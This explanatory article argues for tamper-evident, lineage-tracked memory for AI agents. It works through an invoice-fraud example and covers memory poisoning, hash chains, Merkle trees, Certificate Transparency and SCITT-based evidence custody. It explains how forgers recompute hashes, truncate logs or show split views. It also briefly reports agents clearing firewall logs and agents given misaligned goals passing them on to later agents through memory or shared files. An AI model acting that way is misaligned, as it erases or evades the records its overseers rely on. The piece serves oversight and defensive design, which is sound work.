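# Tamper-evident and lineage-tracked memory as an oversight requirement for autonomous agents

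## Agent memory and the case for making it checkable

Tamper-evident, lineage-tracked memory is a proposed safeguard for AI agents. It stores what an agent remembers so that people outside the organisation running the agent can detect later changes and trace each stored item back to its sources. Researchers have built prototypes. Whether regulators should require it is an open question, and much of the answer depends on how agents store and use what they remember.

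An agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a payment system, with little human direction at each step. The model uses these tools through ordinary software called the harness, which passes text to the model, executes the tool calls the model produces in reply, and usually records what happened. The organisation that deploys and runs the agent is its operator.

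Persistent memory is content that an agent stores in one session and can retrieve in later ones. Each stored item, with its metadata, is a memory entry. Persistent memory is now common. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok, Replika and Mistral's assistant as products with long-term memory, on by default in all but Mistral's. Businesses use it too. According to Anthropic's product announcement *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, Netflix's agents carry staff corrections from one session to the next. Operators would also be reluctant to give it up. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, cites a benchmark of linked tasks spread over several sessions, on which agents with active memory completed over 80% of the tasks and agents relying only on a long prompt completed roughly 45%.

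### From an email to a payment

Suppose a company's accounts-payable agent reads suppliers' mail and pays their invoices. On 3 March, it reads an email giving a supplier's new bank details and saves a summary. On 9 June, it uses that summary to pay an invoice. The supplier then writes to ask why it hasn't received the money.

The case is invented, but government agencies worry about similar ones. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber-security agencies from five countries, includes a scenario in which an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a procurement agent. The attacker then uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments, and the audit logs look legitimate throughout.

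The accounts-payable agent stores some entries because a user asks it to and others on its own, so nobody has to tell it to remember anything on 3 March. Entries can change after they are stored. Du describes memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading, in which the managing step summarises, removes duplicates, resolves contradictions and sometimes deletes. Google's service for agent memory works this way. Google Cloud's *Memory revisions* explains that the service extracts facts from a source and merges them with what it already holds, so one memory can combine material from several requests and sources. By June, the note about the bank account may also contain material from another note about payment terms.

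Each merger can lose something. Du gives the example of an agent with 50 interactions a day that condenses its history at least three times in a week. An instruction from the first day never to call the production database directly may remain after one round but be gone by the third. The fact that the March email came from an unfamiliar address could be lost the same way. Information about sources is usually the first thing lost when software condenses many episodes into one summary, according to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026). These losses can happen without an attacker. In the experiments of *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), agents that kept compressing their experience into memory improved briefly or levelled off, then got worse, in some cases performing worse than the same agents with no memory.

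On 9 June a search, by keyword or by similarity of meaning, retrieves the entry, and the harness inserts it into the model's prompt. The model reads it and produces a call to the payment tool. By then the email may not be in the prompt. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, point out that in such attacks the planting ends before the harmful action begins, so a check that looks at one turn at a time cannot observe both.

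### Three records and five questions

People use "memory" loosely for three different records, and an investigator who confuses them will look in the wrong place. The memory itself is the current text that a search can return. The change history holds earlier versions of that text. The action log records what the agent did, such as opening an email or sending a payment.

Anthropic's platform keeps an agent's memories separate from the records of how they were used and changed. The manual, *Using agent memory*, describes memories as text documents in a folder, which the agent reads and edits with its usual file tools. Every change creates a "memory version", and the agent's reads and writes also appear as tool calls in the session's event stream. The manual describes the versions as immutable, but the operator can blank out the content of an old version or delete a whole memory store along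 with its history.

A full action log makes a separate history of memory changes unnecessary only while the agent is the sole writer, since each of its writes to memory is an action. Staff can also edit memories on Anthropic's platform through a web console, and an automatic process in Google's service merges and deletes them. The accounts-payable agent's action log would not normally include those changes, because the agent did not make them.

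Once the supplier complains, an investigator would want to know five things.

| Question | Where the answer should lie |
|---|---|
| What did the agent remember on 9 June? | The version of the entry current that day, and the action log's record of what the agent retrieved |
| Since when? | The dates in the history of changes |
| From what source? | A link from the entry to the email of 3 March |
| Did anyone change it? | A comparison of versions, if the history itself is intact |
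| Is anything missing? | A comparison with a record that someone else kept |

Investigators can already answer some of these questions from records that commercial platforms keep, but only for a limited time. Anthropic's change history shows which agent and session a memory came from, though a session may have involved many emails. Google lets customers label each revision with the data source behind it. Anthropic may delete past versions after 30 days, except for recent versions of a memory still in use, so the wording of 3 March may not survive until June. Google Cloud keeps revisions for 365 days by default, but the customer can shorten that period or switch the history off. Once someone deletes a memory there, its revisions stay readable for at most 48 hours, so if an employee deletes the bank-details entry on 10 June, an investigator who arrives on the 15th finds nothing to read. In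 both products, the operator has power over the evidence, and the operator's own conduct may be in dispute.

### What a check can establish

The tools for making memory checkable are old and mostly simple. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. Changing one digit of the account number changes the fingerprint. A digital signature is a code that someone computes from data with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can use it to verify that a holder of the secret key signed exactly that data.

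These methods are meant to establish different properties of a record. A record has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since they were added, and completeness if it includes every relevant event. Lineage is the record of which sources and earlier entries a given memory entry came from. A record can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a history with perfect integrity can still lack the March email. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a proposal for storing evidence about agents' conduct, appropriately limits what it claims for publishing a hash, which supports the claim that a file existed in a given form by a given time and has not changed undetected. Other controls are needed to establish who wrote the file and with what authority.

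A valid signature does not show that a memory is true. Ouyang and Hou (2026) observe in *MemLineage* that when an agent summarises hostile material and stores the summary, the summary is still an authentic product of that agent. The signature on the bank-details note verifies equally well whether the email came from the supplier or from a thief. Lineage links the note to the email but does not show that the email was honest. No fingerprint would have revealed whose account it was, though a phone call to the supplier on a known number might have. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish what influenced a decision from what supports it, and note that a false memory can cause an action without supporting it.

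A tamper-evident record lets someone detect a later change but doesn't prevent it, so a person who controls the disk can still overwrite an entry. Linking entries by their hashes, in a hash chain, makes a clumsy edit show up as an inconsistency, but a thorough forger can recompute the hashes. Zhang (2026) acknowledges this limit in *Right to History*, which describes PunkGo, Zhang's software for keeping a tamper-evident log of agents' actions on a personal computer. The log withstands tampering by the agents themselves, but someone with full administrative control of the machine can stop the program, alter the stored data and rebuild the whole structure of hashes. The false history would then be internally consistent, and detecting it would require an earlier fingerprint of the log held by someone else.

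### The proposed requirement

The requirement would apply to operators whose agents can take consequential actions based on persistent memory. They would have to record every creation, change and deletion of a memory entry, and someone other than the operator would have to be able to detect any later alteration or removal in that record. Each memory entry would also have to identify the sources and earlier entries from which the agent or other software derived it.

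This rule combines demands that different authors make separately. It does not require entries to be true or the record to be public. An operator could still delete an entry, leaving a tombstone, which is a note in the log that the entry existed and why it was deleted. The rule's weakness is that the operator must record everything, but checking that the record is unaltered and every listed source is in place would not show an outsider that nothing was left out.

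At least three kinds of adversary could be behind the missing payment, and they call for different defences.

An outsider may have planted the content by sending the email. Such a person never touches the company's records. The agent stores the summary through its normal path, every hash matches, and a tamper-evident log faithfully preserves the lie. What might help is lineage put to use before the payment, with a rule that refuses to send money on the authority of an unverified email. (Attacks of this kind go by the name of memory poisoning.)

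The operator may have edited the history. Perhaps an employee added the account number by hand in May, and a manager now wants the entry to be dated 3 March and to cite the email. A rule inside the operator's own software does little to stop the people who administer it. The defence has to come from someone outside who holds earlier fingerprints or a separate record of the same events.

An agent may also be able to write to its own records. It must be able to write to its memory, but it does not need to alter the history of changes or the action log. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a software-update agent that is told to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and does both because its permissions allow it. They recommend isolating agents where they cannot write to logs. This is ordinary access control and takes fewer resources than the other two defences,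 but it would not stop an agent from misusing the memory it is supposed to write. Lin and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers gave agents misaligned goals, and the agents could leave those goals in stored state for a later agent to pursue. When the memory feature was disabled, some passed the goals on through shared files.

### Who asks for it

The broadest call for something similar is the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which came from a meeting of researchers, AI companies and government bodies in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report on agents sets out ten principles. The auditability principle says an agent's decisions and actions must remain "reconstructible and verifiable by authorised parties", both during a run and afterwards. Its suggested practices include keeping tamper-evident action logs and recording how retrieved information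 influenced decisions. The report discusses memory mainly under another principle, runtime assurance, which asks developers to validate new information before it enters long-term memory and to keep earlier states they can return to. The report therefore recommends tamper-evidence for actions and ways to repair memory, but does not connect the two. The auditability principle also does not require the "authorised parties" to be outsiders.

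That emphasis on actions is typical. The six cyber-security agencies recommend unified audit logs of all exchanges between agents. Zhang argues that individuals have a right to a complete, verifiable record of every agent action on their own hardware. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* is about messages, human approvals and tool calls. The EU's AI Act likewise requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Practice falls short of even this. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that none keeps a record of its runs that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

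Proposals about memory are fewer and more recent. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a design for agent infrastructure, raises the possibility of memory that records which facts influenced which decisions, so that correcting a source would show what else to withdraw. *Always-On Agents* makes the strongest argument for putting lineage first, which is that without it an action cannot be attributed to anything and there is no path to follow when deleting or undoing. Lin and colleagues come closest to a written requirement. Their "Verifiable Memory Governance" consists of five capabilities, one of which requires every entry to carry a record tracing it back to the original write through any summaries or mergers. The other four cover authorising writes, limiting who can retrieve what, rolling back, and verified forgetting, but the list does not include tamper-evidence.

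Some designs do combine signed entries with lineage records. *MutMem* (2026), itself a scheme for cryptographically authorised changes to memory, treats both as established prior art and cites MemLineage as an example. But Ouyang and Hou designed MemLineage to defend against the outsider with the email. They assume that nobody has compromised the machine running the agent or its keys, and an operator who wants to rewrite the March entries controls both.

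## How hash chains and Merkle trees reveal changes

In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint depends on every entry before it, so changing an entry causes a mismatch that a check can find.

Suppose the company in the invoice case keeps a single log of memory changes and payments, and the log has four entries by the evening of 9 June. Next to each entry mᵢ, the software stores a hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ mᵢ)

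Here H is a standard hash function such as SHA-256, which outputs 32 bytes, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so the software starts from a fixed value h₀, such as a block of zeros.

| Entry | Content | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| m₁ | 10 February: the agent saves the supplier's payment terms | h₁ = H(h₀ ‖ m₁) |
| m₂ | 3 March: the agent saves new bank details; source: email | h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ m₂) |
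| m₃ | 14 April: the memory service merges the two notes | h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ m₃) |
| m₄ | 9 June: the agent retrieves the merged note and pays the invoice | h₄ = H(h₃ ‖ m₄) |

After the supplier complains, a manager edits entry 2 so that its source reads "email, confirmed by phone". An investigator then checks each entry in the log by joining its text to the stored hash before it, hashing the result, and comparing that with the hash stored beside the entry. Entry 2 fails because the edited text no longer produces h₂. The other three pass because their text and the stored hashes they build on are unchanged.

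The manager can repair entry 2 by storing a new h₂, but that breaks entry 3, whose hash depended on the old h₂. Each repair moves the failure to the next entry, until the manager has repaired the last one.

| What the manager changes | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m₂ only | pass | **fail** | pass | pass |
| m₂ and h₂ | pass | pass | **fail** | pass |
| m₂, h₂ and h₃ | pass | pass | pass | **fail** |
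| m₂, h₂, h₃ and h₄ | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Deletes m₄ and h₄ | pass | pass | pass | gone |

Recomputing every later hash takes only a short script. The function H is public and uses no secret, and a laptop can compute millions of hashes in seconds.

Deleting the payment of 9 June is easier still. The remaining three entries form a valid chain, because a chain doesn't record how many entries it should have. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, call this a truncation attack and consider it a natural move for an intruder, who will want to remove the most recent entries.

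Anyone outside the company who has a copy of the original h₄ can detect both forgeries. An outsider who has only h₃ would notice the rewriting, which changes h₃, but would miss the deletion of entry 4. The changes an outsider can detect therefore depend on how recent their hash is.

### A chain in a current memory system

At least one memory system for agents already keeps a hash-chained log. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes an open-source program that stores agents' memories on hardware the user controls. The program keeps its audit log in a separate database file. Each entry's hash covers the entry's fields and the previous hash, and the verification routine checks the entries in order and stops at the first mismatch.

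To catch truncation, the program also keeps an anchor file containing the log's length and latest hash. If someone shortens the log but leaves the anchor file alone, the two no longer match. But the file is on the same machine as the log, and Bhardwaj and colleagues state that it is "not a remote trust anchor". A manager with administrator access could rewrite both, and the system's threat model excludes anyone with direct access to the stored files.

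The check can also miss deleted entries when the program fails to write to the anchor file. The program records the failure and keeps logging, but until the next successful update the file describes an older, shorter log. If someone cut the log back to that length, it would pass the check.

The same program seals its receipts for memory writes, using a secret key on current databases and a plain hash on older ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues say the plain hash can catch accidental corruption but not a malicious writer. The audit chain also uses plain hashes, so the same caution should apply to it.

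They ran eleven test scenarios 200 times each, and the program behaved correctly in 2,199 of the 2,200 runs. But no scenario tampers with the audit chain, so their tests give little evidence of how well it works. The omission matters because they also report ten cases in which something they had built and connected was ineffective or misleading in use, and all ten were present while the test scenarios passed.

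### Replacing the key after every entry

A secret key can make rewriting the log harder. The software can use the key to attach a message authentication code (MAC) to each entry. A MAC is a fingerprint computed from the data and the key, and nobody can produce a valid one without the key. But the logging machine needs the key to write entries, so an intruder who takes over the machine also gets the key.

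Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, a 1998 conference paper, dealt with this by changing the key after every entry. Their journal article *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999) followed a year later. Logs with this property are called forward-secure. The log begins with a secret key k₁, and a trusted machine elsewhere has a copy. For each entry, the logging machine does four things:

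1. It extends the hash chain to get hᵢ.
2. It computes a MAC of hᵢ with the current key kᵢ and stores it with the entry.
3. It hashes kᵢ to get the next key, kᵢ₊₁.
4. It erases kᵢ beyond recovery.

An intruder who breaks in on the night of 9 June finds four entries and the key k₅. Hashing works in only one direction, so the intruder cannot recover k₂ from k₅, and therefore cannot make a valid MAC for an edited entry 2.

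Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that after the break-in the intruder controls what the machine writes, and that a deletion can be detected only when the machine next contacts the trusted one. They therefore say contact should be more frequent when the danger is greater. If the designers expect a break-in every minute, the machine should send its entries away at least once or twice a minute.

One of the two weaknesses Ma and Tsudik found is truncation. An intruder can still remove the newest entries until the logging machine closes the log with a final entry, because before then the trusted machine has no record of how many entries the log should have.

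The other weakness comes from a shortcut in checking. An auditor who inspects the log early recomputes the whole hash chain but sends only the newest hash and its MAC to the trusted machine. An intruder can edit entry 2, recompute the later hashes and add an entry 5 with a valid MAC made from k₅. The auditor then accepts the forged log, and the forgery goes undetected until someone with the first key checks the MACs on entries 2, 3 and 4 individually. Ma and Tsudik fold every new MAC into one running code for the whole log. An intruder cannot remove entry 4's contribution from that code, so a shortened log no longer matches it.

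An operator who kept the first key, k₁, can still rewrite the log, because anyone with k₁ can hash it forward to k₂, k₃ and k₄ and compute valid MACs for a rewritten history. The trusted machine computes the same keys to check the log, so the scheme protects outsiders only if the operator has no access to that machine and no other copy of k₁. In practice, the operator may well create the key. Axoflow's *The secure-logging manual page*, which documents a forward-secure module for a current logging program, instructs whoever installs the module to create an initial key on the logging machine and keep it secret. At the company in the invoice case, that person would be an employee.

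In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach point out that forward-secure logging assumes the log keeper is honest until a break-in. They prefer to assume that nobody trusts the log keeper at any point, which is the better assumption for a dispute about the operator's own conduct.

### What a signature covers

Another drawback of MACs is that an outside auditor who can verify one can also forge one, because both tasks use the same key. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) uses digital signatures instead, so an auditor can check entries without being able to write new ones.

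Signing each entry also ties it to a particular key, which a bare hash chain does not do. If the agent, the memory service and the staff console each have their own key, an investigator can tell which of them signed the change of 14 April. A manager who rewrites entry 2 must then obtain the right key as well as recompute the hashes, though needing the key is no obstacle if the company's administrators hold all the keys.

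Signatures cannot replace the chain, however. If the manager deletes entry 3, the signatures on entries 1, 2 and 4 still verify, because each covers only its own text. The chain reveals the gap because hashing entry 4 with h₂ does not produce h₄.

A signature or hash applies to a string of bytes, but an investigator cares about what those bytes mean. Two programs can write the same entry as different bytes. For example, one may write an amount as 100 and the other as 100.0, or they may put the date and payee in a different order. The hashes then differ although the meaning is the same, so a record that nobody has tampered with fails the check.

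A worse problem arises when two different entries share one byte form. Suppose the software joins the account number and the amount with nothing between them. Account 4471 with amount 2500 becomes 44712500, and so does account 44712 with amount 500. The same signature is valid for both readings, so the manager can choose whichever is convenient.

The solution is a canonical encoding, a rule that turns each entry into exactly one sequence of bytes that can be read in only one way. It fixes the order of the fields, the boundaries between them and the format of numbers. Zhang hashes a canonical encoding of each event in PunkGo, and SuperLocalMemory seals its write receipts over canonical JSON, a standardised form of a common text format for structured data. Outside auditors need the encoding rule in writing. Without it, they can recompute a hash only by running the operator's software, which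 is part of what they are checking.

### Merkle trees

Hash chains become harder for outsiders to check as a log grows. An auditor who kept h₄ in June and returns when the log has a million entries must go through every entry added since then to confirm that the current log continues the old one. To show the supplier that one old entry is in the log, the company must also send every later entry, or at least a hash of each.

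A Merkle tree shortens both jobs by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one top hash remains. Suppose the company had used a tree instead of a chain, and the log has eight entries by the end of June:

```
                      T8
              /                \
          A1234                A5678
         /     \              /     \
      A12       A34        A56       A78
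     /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
    A1   A2   A3   A4    A5   A6   A7   A8
```

A2 is the hash of entry 2, A12 is the hash of A1 and A2 joined together, and so on up to the top hash T8. Any change to entry 2 changes A2, A12, A1234 and T8. (Crosby and Wallach also put a 0 in front of each entry and a 1 in front of each pair before hashing. This is another precaution against double readings, since without it someone could present a pair of hashes as if it were an entry.)

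Suppose the supplier's lawyer holds T8 and wants to know whether entry 2, as the company now presents it, is really in the log. The company hands over the entry and three hashes: A1, A34 and A5678. These hashes are an inclusion proof. The lawyer computes:

1. A2, from the text of entry 2
2. A12, from A1 and A2
3. A1234, from A12 and A34
4. the top hash, from A1234 and A5678

If the result equals T8, the entry is second in the log that T8 describes. The company cannot make an edited entry fit by supplying different values for the three hashes, because it would have to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, and nobody knows how to do that. The lawyer also never sees the text of the other seven entries, which may concern other suppliers.

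A consistency proof shows that a newer log extends an older one without altering it. Suppose an auditor kept the top hash from when the log had six entries. Call it T6. At that time the tree had A1234 on one side and A56 on the other, so T6 is the hash of those two. To connect T6 with T8, the company supplies A1234, A56 and A78, and the auditor makes two comparisons:

- H(A1234 ‖ A56) must equal T6
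- H(A1234 ‖ H(A56 ‖ A78)) must equal T8

If the manager edited entry 2 between T6 and T8, A1234 has a different value under T8 than under T6. No single value can satisfy both comparisons, so the company cannot produce a valid proof.

As with a chain, the auditor catches the edit only because T6 left the company before it happened.

### How large the proofs are

An inclusion proof needs at most one hash for each level of the tree below the top, and doubling the log adds only one level. A log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries has 20 such levels, so the proof takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

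| Entries in the log | Hashes needed, at most | Size at 32 bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 96 bytes |
| 10,000 | 14 | 448 bytes |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 640 bytes |
| 80,000,000 | 27 | 864 bytes |

The 448 bytes for 10,000 entries match what Zhang reports for PunkGo. For the largest log, Crosby and Wallach collected four million log messages from thirteen of their department's servers and replayed them 20 times to make 80 million. In their prototype, an inclusion proof for a randomly chosen entry averaged 3,100 bytes. That is more than the table gives for the simple proofs described above, mainly because each hash, though only 20 bytes long, came with another 20 bytes of search data, and each proof covered the path to the newest entry as well as the path to the one requested.

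A hash chain would have needed an average of 40 million hashes, or 800 megabytes, for the same task. The prototype's consistency proofs ranged from about 1,200 bytes for log versions roughly two entries apart to 2,500 bytes for versions two million entries apart. One signature on a top hash also covers every entry beneath it, which can save processor time because signing after each entry took 83% of the prototype's total.

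### Asking for more than one entry

An inclusion proof covers only one entry, so it does not show that the company has handed over every entry about the supplier. Crosby and Wallach address this by storing a summary of the entries below each point in the tree, such as the largest payment, and including the summaries in the hashes. When an auditor asks for all payments above $10,000, the company can leave out a branch only if its summary shows no payment that large. The company must choose what to summarise when it sets up the log, so an auditor cannot later search in this way for anything the summaries don't cover.

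These checks work only if someone carries them out. Crosby and Wallach observe that a log keeper who knows nobody will ever examine a particular top hash can tamper with the entries beneath it, so every top hash needs some chance of being audited. Auditing a hash chain takes a lot of work because each auditor must eventually receive every entry. With a tree, auditors can check a sample of entries or only those that concern them, and a log keeper who tampers regularly is almost certain to be caught. Crosby and Wallach suggest that independent accounting firms could run such audits on their clients' log servers.

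## How outside checkpoints stop a log keeper from showing two histories

Every check on a Merkle tree starts from a top hash that the company gave to someone outside. In practice, the company would hand over a checkpoint, a signed statement of the log's length and top hash at a given time. But a dishonest company could keep two logs and give its auditor a checkpoint of one and the supplier's lawyer a checkpoint of the other. Every proof would verify for both. Engineers call this a split view, and a person who sees only one log cannot detect it.

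Much of the practical experience with public, checkable logs comes from the certificates that identify websites.

### Certificate Transparency

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a file that ties the site's name to a public key. The browser accepts the certificate if an organisation it trusts, called a certificate authority, has signed it. Any trusted authority can sign a certificate for any site, so one bad authority puts every site at risk.

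In 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper began work that year on what became Certificate Transparency, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the Internet, issued their design in 2013. It does not prevent an authority from issuing a false certificate. It makes the certificate public, so that someone can notice. The process has seven steps:

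1. A site's owner asks an authority for a certificate. The authority prepares a preliminary version, marked so that browsers will reject it, and submits it to several public logs.
2. Each log operator returns a signed promise to add the certificate to its log within a fixed period, typically 24 hours.
3. The authority attaches these promises to the final certificate and gives it to the site's owner.
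4. Each log operator adds the certificate to a Merkle tree and signs a new checkpoint.
5. Monitors read the new entries in all the logs and look for names they care about. A site's owner can run a monitor or subscribe to one.
6. Auditors ask for inclusion proofs, to see whether log operators kept their promises, and for consistency proofs, to see whether each new tree extends the old one.
7. Browsers reject a certificate that arrives without enough promises.

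The last step gives authorities a reason to take part, because a certificate that browsers reject is little use to a website. Google began applying the rule in Chrome in 2015, with one class of certificate. In 2016 it added all new certificates from Symantec, an authority that had issued 187 certificates without the site owners' knowledge, and in 2018 it extended the rule to every authority. Firefox followed on desktop computers in February 2025. Chrome and Safari now require two promises for certificates valid for up to 180 days and three for longer ones.

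Browser makers, certificate authorities and network companies run the logs today. Google and Apple each keep a list of the logs they accept, under separate policies. The volume of certificates strains the logs, so operators commonly divide them by the year certificates expire. Operators have also been moving to a format that stores the Merkle tree in small blocks called tiles, which should be faster and easier to run.

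### How outsiders expose a split view

Suppose the invoice company's log has eight entries at the end of June. The auditor holds a checkpoint of the true log, with top hash T8. The lawyer holds a checkpoint of a second log, with top hash U8, in which the source of entry 2 reads "email, confirmed by phone". Each log is internally consistent.

If the auditor and the lawyer compare checkpoints, they find that the company signed two different top hashes for the same log length. The signatures prove misconduct, and the two can show them to a judge without disclosing any entries. If the auditor's checkpoint covers only six entries, they can ask the company for a consistency proof connecting it to the lawyer's. The company cannot produce one if the logs already differed in the first six entries. It also cannot merge the two logs later without being detected, so it has to prevent the auditor and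 the lawyer from ever comparing checkpoints.

Exchanging checkpoints in this way, often called gossip, works only if readers know about each other. Witnesses, which are independent parties that check and sign checkpoints, remove that need. A witness receives each new checkpoint with a consistency proof from the last one it signed, and adds its own signature only if the proof verifies. Readers reject any checkpoint without enough witness signatures. A witness needs to store only one length and one hash for each log, and never sees an entry.

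How many signatures are enough depends on how many witnesses might cheat. Say there are n witnesses, readers require k signatures, and f of the witnesses are dishonest and will sign anything. An honest witness follows only one of the two logs. To get both accepted, the company needs k − f honest signatures on each, and there are only n − f honest witnesses to supply them. A split view is therefore impossible if

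2(k − f) > n − f, which is the same as 2k > n + f.

With five witnesses and three required signatures, a split view needs only one dishonest witness. Requiring four signatures protects readers against two dishonest witnesses. Requiring all five protects against four, but then one offline witness blocks every new checkpoint.

In Certificate Transparency, a log operator working with a corrupt certificate authority could show a false certificate to one victim's browser and hide it from the monitors. Requiring promises from two or three logs makes this harder because more than one log would have to take part.

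### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Certificate Transparency has caught real errors, though not always promptly. *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), by the network company Cloudflare, describes how Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for one of Cloudflare's addresses without permission. Millions of devices use the service at that address to look up websites. Fina issued the first certificate in February 2024 and the last in August 2025, and said it had been testing its own systems. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

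Outsiders raised the alarm in posts on a news forum and a public mailing list in the first days of September 2025. Fina had revoked nine of the twelve certificates by then, and it revoked the other three within a day of hearing from Cloudflare.

Cloudflare had the strongest reason to look for the certificates, but it missed them even though they had been visible in public logs for up to eighteen months. The company runs its own logs and a monitoring service for customers. But its monitor did not send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses, its filters could not handle the number of certificates it manages, and it had not turned on alerts for all its own domains. Staff also misjudged two private reports before the public one alerted them to the problem.

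Cloudflare calls the detection "a lucky one". Browsers require proof that a certificate was logged, but most programs that look up website addresses do not. Fina could have issued the certificates without logging them, and programs that trusted Fina would still have accepted them.

### What carries over to agent memory

The cryptography used for public logs works almost unchanged for private ones. Witnesses and auditors can compare a private log's checkpoints just as easily, because a top hash reveals nothing readable about the entries. The parts of the system that depend on people and incentives transfer less well.

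| Certificates | Agent memory |
|---|---|
| Anyone can read every entry | Outsiders can hold hashes, but need permission to read entries |
| A site's owner knows which certificates it requested | Few outsiders know what an agent ought to remember |
| Browsers reject a certificate that nobody has logged | An agent can use a memory that nobody has logged |
| Witnesses and auditors compare checkpoints | The same |

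The missing enforcement is the more serious gap. Browsers can reject a certificate that lacks proof of logging, but an operator can use a memory entry inside its own systems without any outsider checking it. Logging agent memory therefore depends on the operator's choice, just as Fina's certificates came to light only because the authority chose to submit them to the logs.

An outside party that an agent deals with, such as the company's bank, could take over part of the browser's role. The bank could refuse payment orders from agents unless each came with proof that the company had logged the payment and the state of the agent's memory at that moment. The bank would need a reason to turn away business, probably a law or a rule of the payment network.

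The supplier in the invoice case could act as a watcher, much like a site's owner, because it knows its own bank details. If the company had let suppliers look up what its agent held about them, this one could have reported the wrong account number in March. Most memories have no outsider who can check them this way. Nobody outside the company knows whether an agent's note about how the finance director likes reports laid out is correct, and few would care. Entries like these have to be watched by someone with a duty to look and a right of access, such as an auditor or regulator. Cloudflare's experience suggests that there should also be some check that they actually look.

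### An independent custodian for action records

The IETF has a general design for logs of this kind, the SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) architecture, which became a proposed standard, RFC 9943, in June 2026. An issuer signs a statement, and a transparency service adds it to an append-only log and returns a signed receipt. A relying party can later check both the statement and the receipt.

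*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) applies this to agents. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that an individual can submit and that has no official standing. The agent's operator is the issuer. The transparency service is an "evidence custodian", independent of the operator and with no financial or operational interest in how the agent behaves. The relying parties are auditors, regulators, insurers and trading partners, who must be able to check records without the operator's help. Emirdag works for VERIDIC, whose custody infrastructure is proprietary according to *Evidence Envelope Specification* (Emirdag, 2026), so the company stands to gain if custodians become mandatory.

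The operator must create one record for each "material action". An action is material if it does at least one of the following:

- transfers value
- creates, changes or ends a legal obligation
- accesses, changes or transmits regulated data
- produces a decision that materially affects a person's rights or interests
- commits something to an external system that nobody can trivially undo

Emirdag adds that operators should treat any autonomous action with externally observable consequences as material.

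The operator signs each record and links it to the one before. In the formulas below, pᵢ is the payload of record i (its content in a canonical encoding), tᵢ is the time of the action in milliseconds, and a is the agent's identifier:

cᵢ = SHA-256(pᵢ)

hᵢ = SHA-256(cᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁ ‖ tᵢ ‖ a)

Emirdag calls hᵢ the chain_hash. The second formula adds the time and the identifier to the hash chain from the invoice example, so the custodian can check who acted and when without reading the payload. The identifier's length comes before it to prevent ambiguity.

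Before admitting a record, the custodian checks its sequence number and its link to the previous record. It also rejects the record unless the operator's software captured the action within 300 seconds of submission. This limits backdating but doesn't prevent it, because the rules don't limit how long before capture the action may have taken place. A record submitted in June could claim an action in March, and a reader would have to notice the June capture time to catch the discrepancy. After admitting a record, the custodian issues a receipt, signed with its own key, that states the record's chain_hash, position and time of admission.

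If the company's manager later rewrote the 9 June payment record, anyone holding the receipt could detect the change. But Emirdag overstates what the receipt can do by calling it equivalent to a Merkle inclusion proof, since linking an old record to the newest one in a hash chain requires going through every record in between.

The custodian must also guarantee that all readers see the same version of the chain, but Emirdag specifies no witnesses or checkpoint exchange that would let readers verify this. The design moves the power to create a split view from the operator to the custodian. Emirdag acknowledges that the two could collude undetected and calls this "the fundamental limitation of any two-party evidence system". Witnesses are the obvious remedy, and they would matter most where the operator chooses and pays the custodian, because the custodian then has an incentive to keep the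 operator's business.

### Actions without memories

The material-action test leaves out most of the history that matters in the invoice case.

| Event | Would the April 2026 draft require a record? |
|---|---|
| 10 February: the agent saves payment terms | No |
| 3 March: the agent saves the new bank details | No, unless the details count as regulated data |
| 14 April: the memory service merges the two notes | No, on the same condition |
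| 9 June: the agent pays the invoice | Yes |

An investigator could not trace the payment back to the email from the payment record either. Its `parent_record_id` field can point to an earlier action in the same workflow, but no field identifies a memory entry or its sources. The record does include a hash of the agent's raw input. If the company has kept the full prompt of 9 June, an investigator could use the hash to confirm that the prompt contained the bank-details note, but could not tell where the note came from.

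Emirdag posted a second version on 12 October 2026, but the working group has not adopted it. It is one of 39 related documents on the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page, many of them rival formats for recording what agents do. According to slides from the group's July meeting (IETF, 2026), seven parties tested their formats against one another. Each had its own rules for turning a record into bytes and an identifier, so an auditor would need a separate procedure for each.

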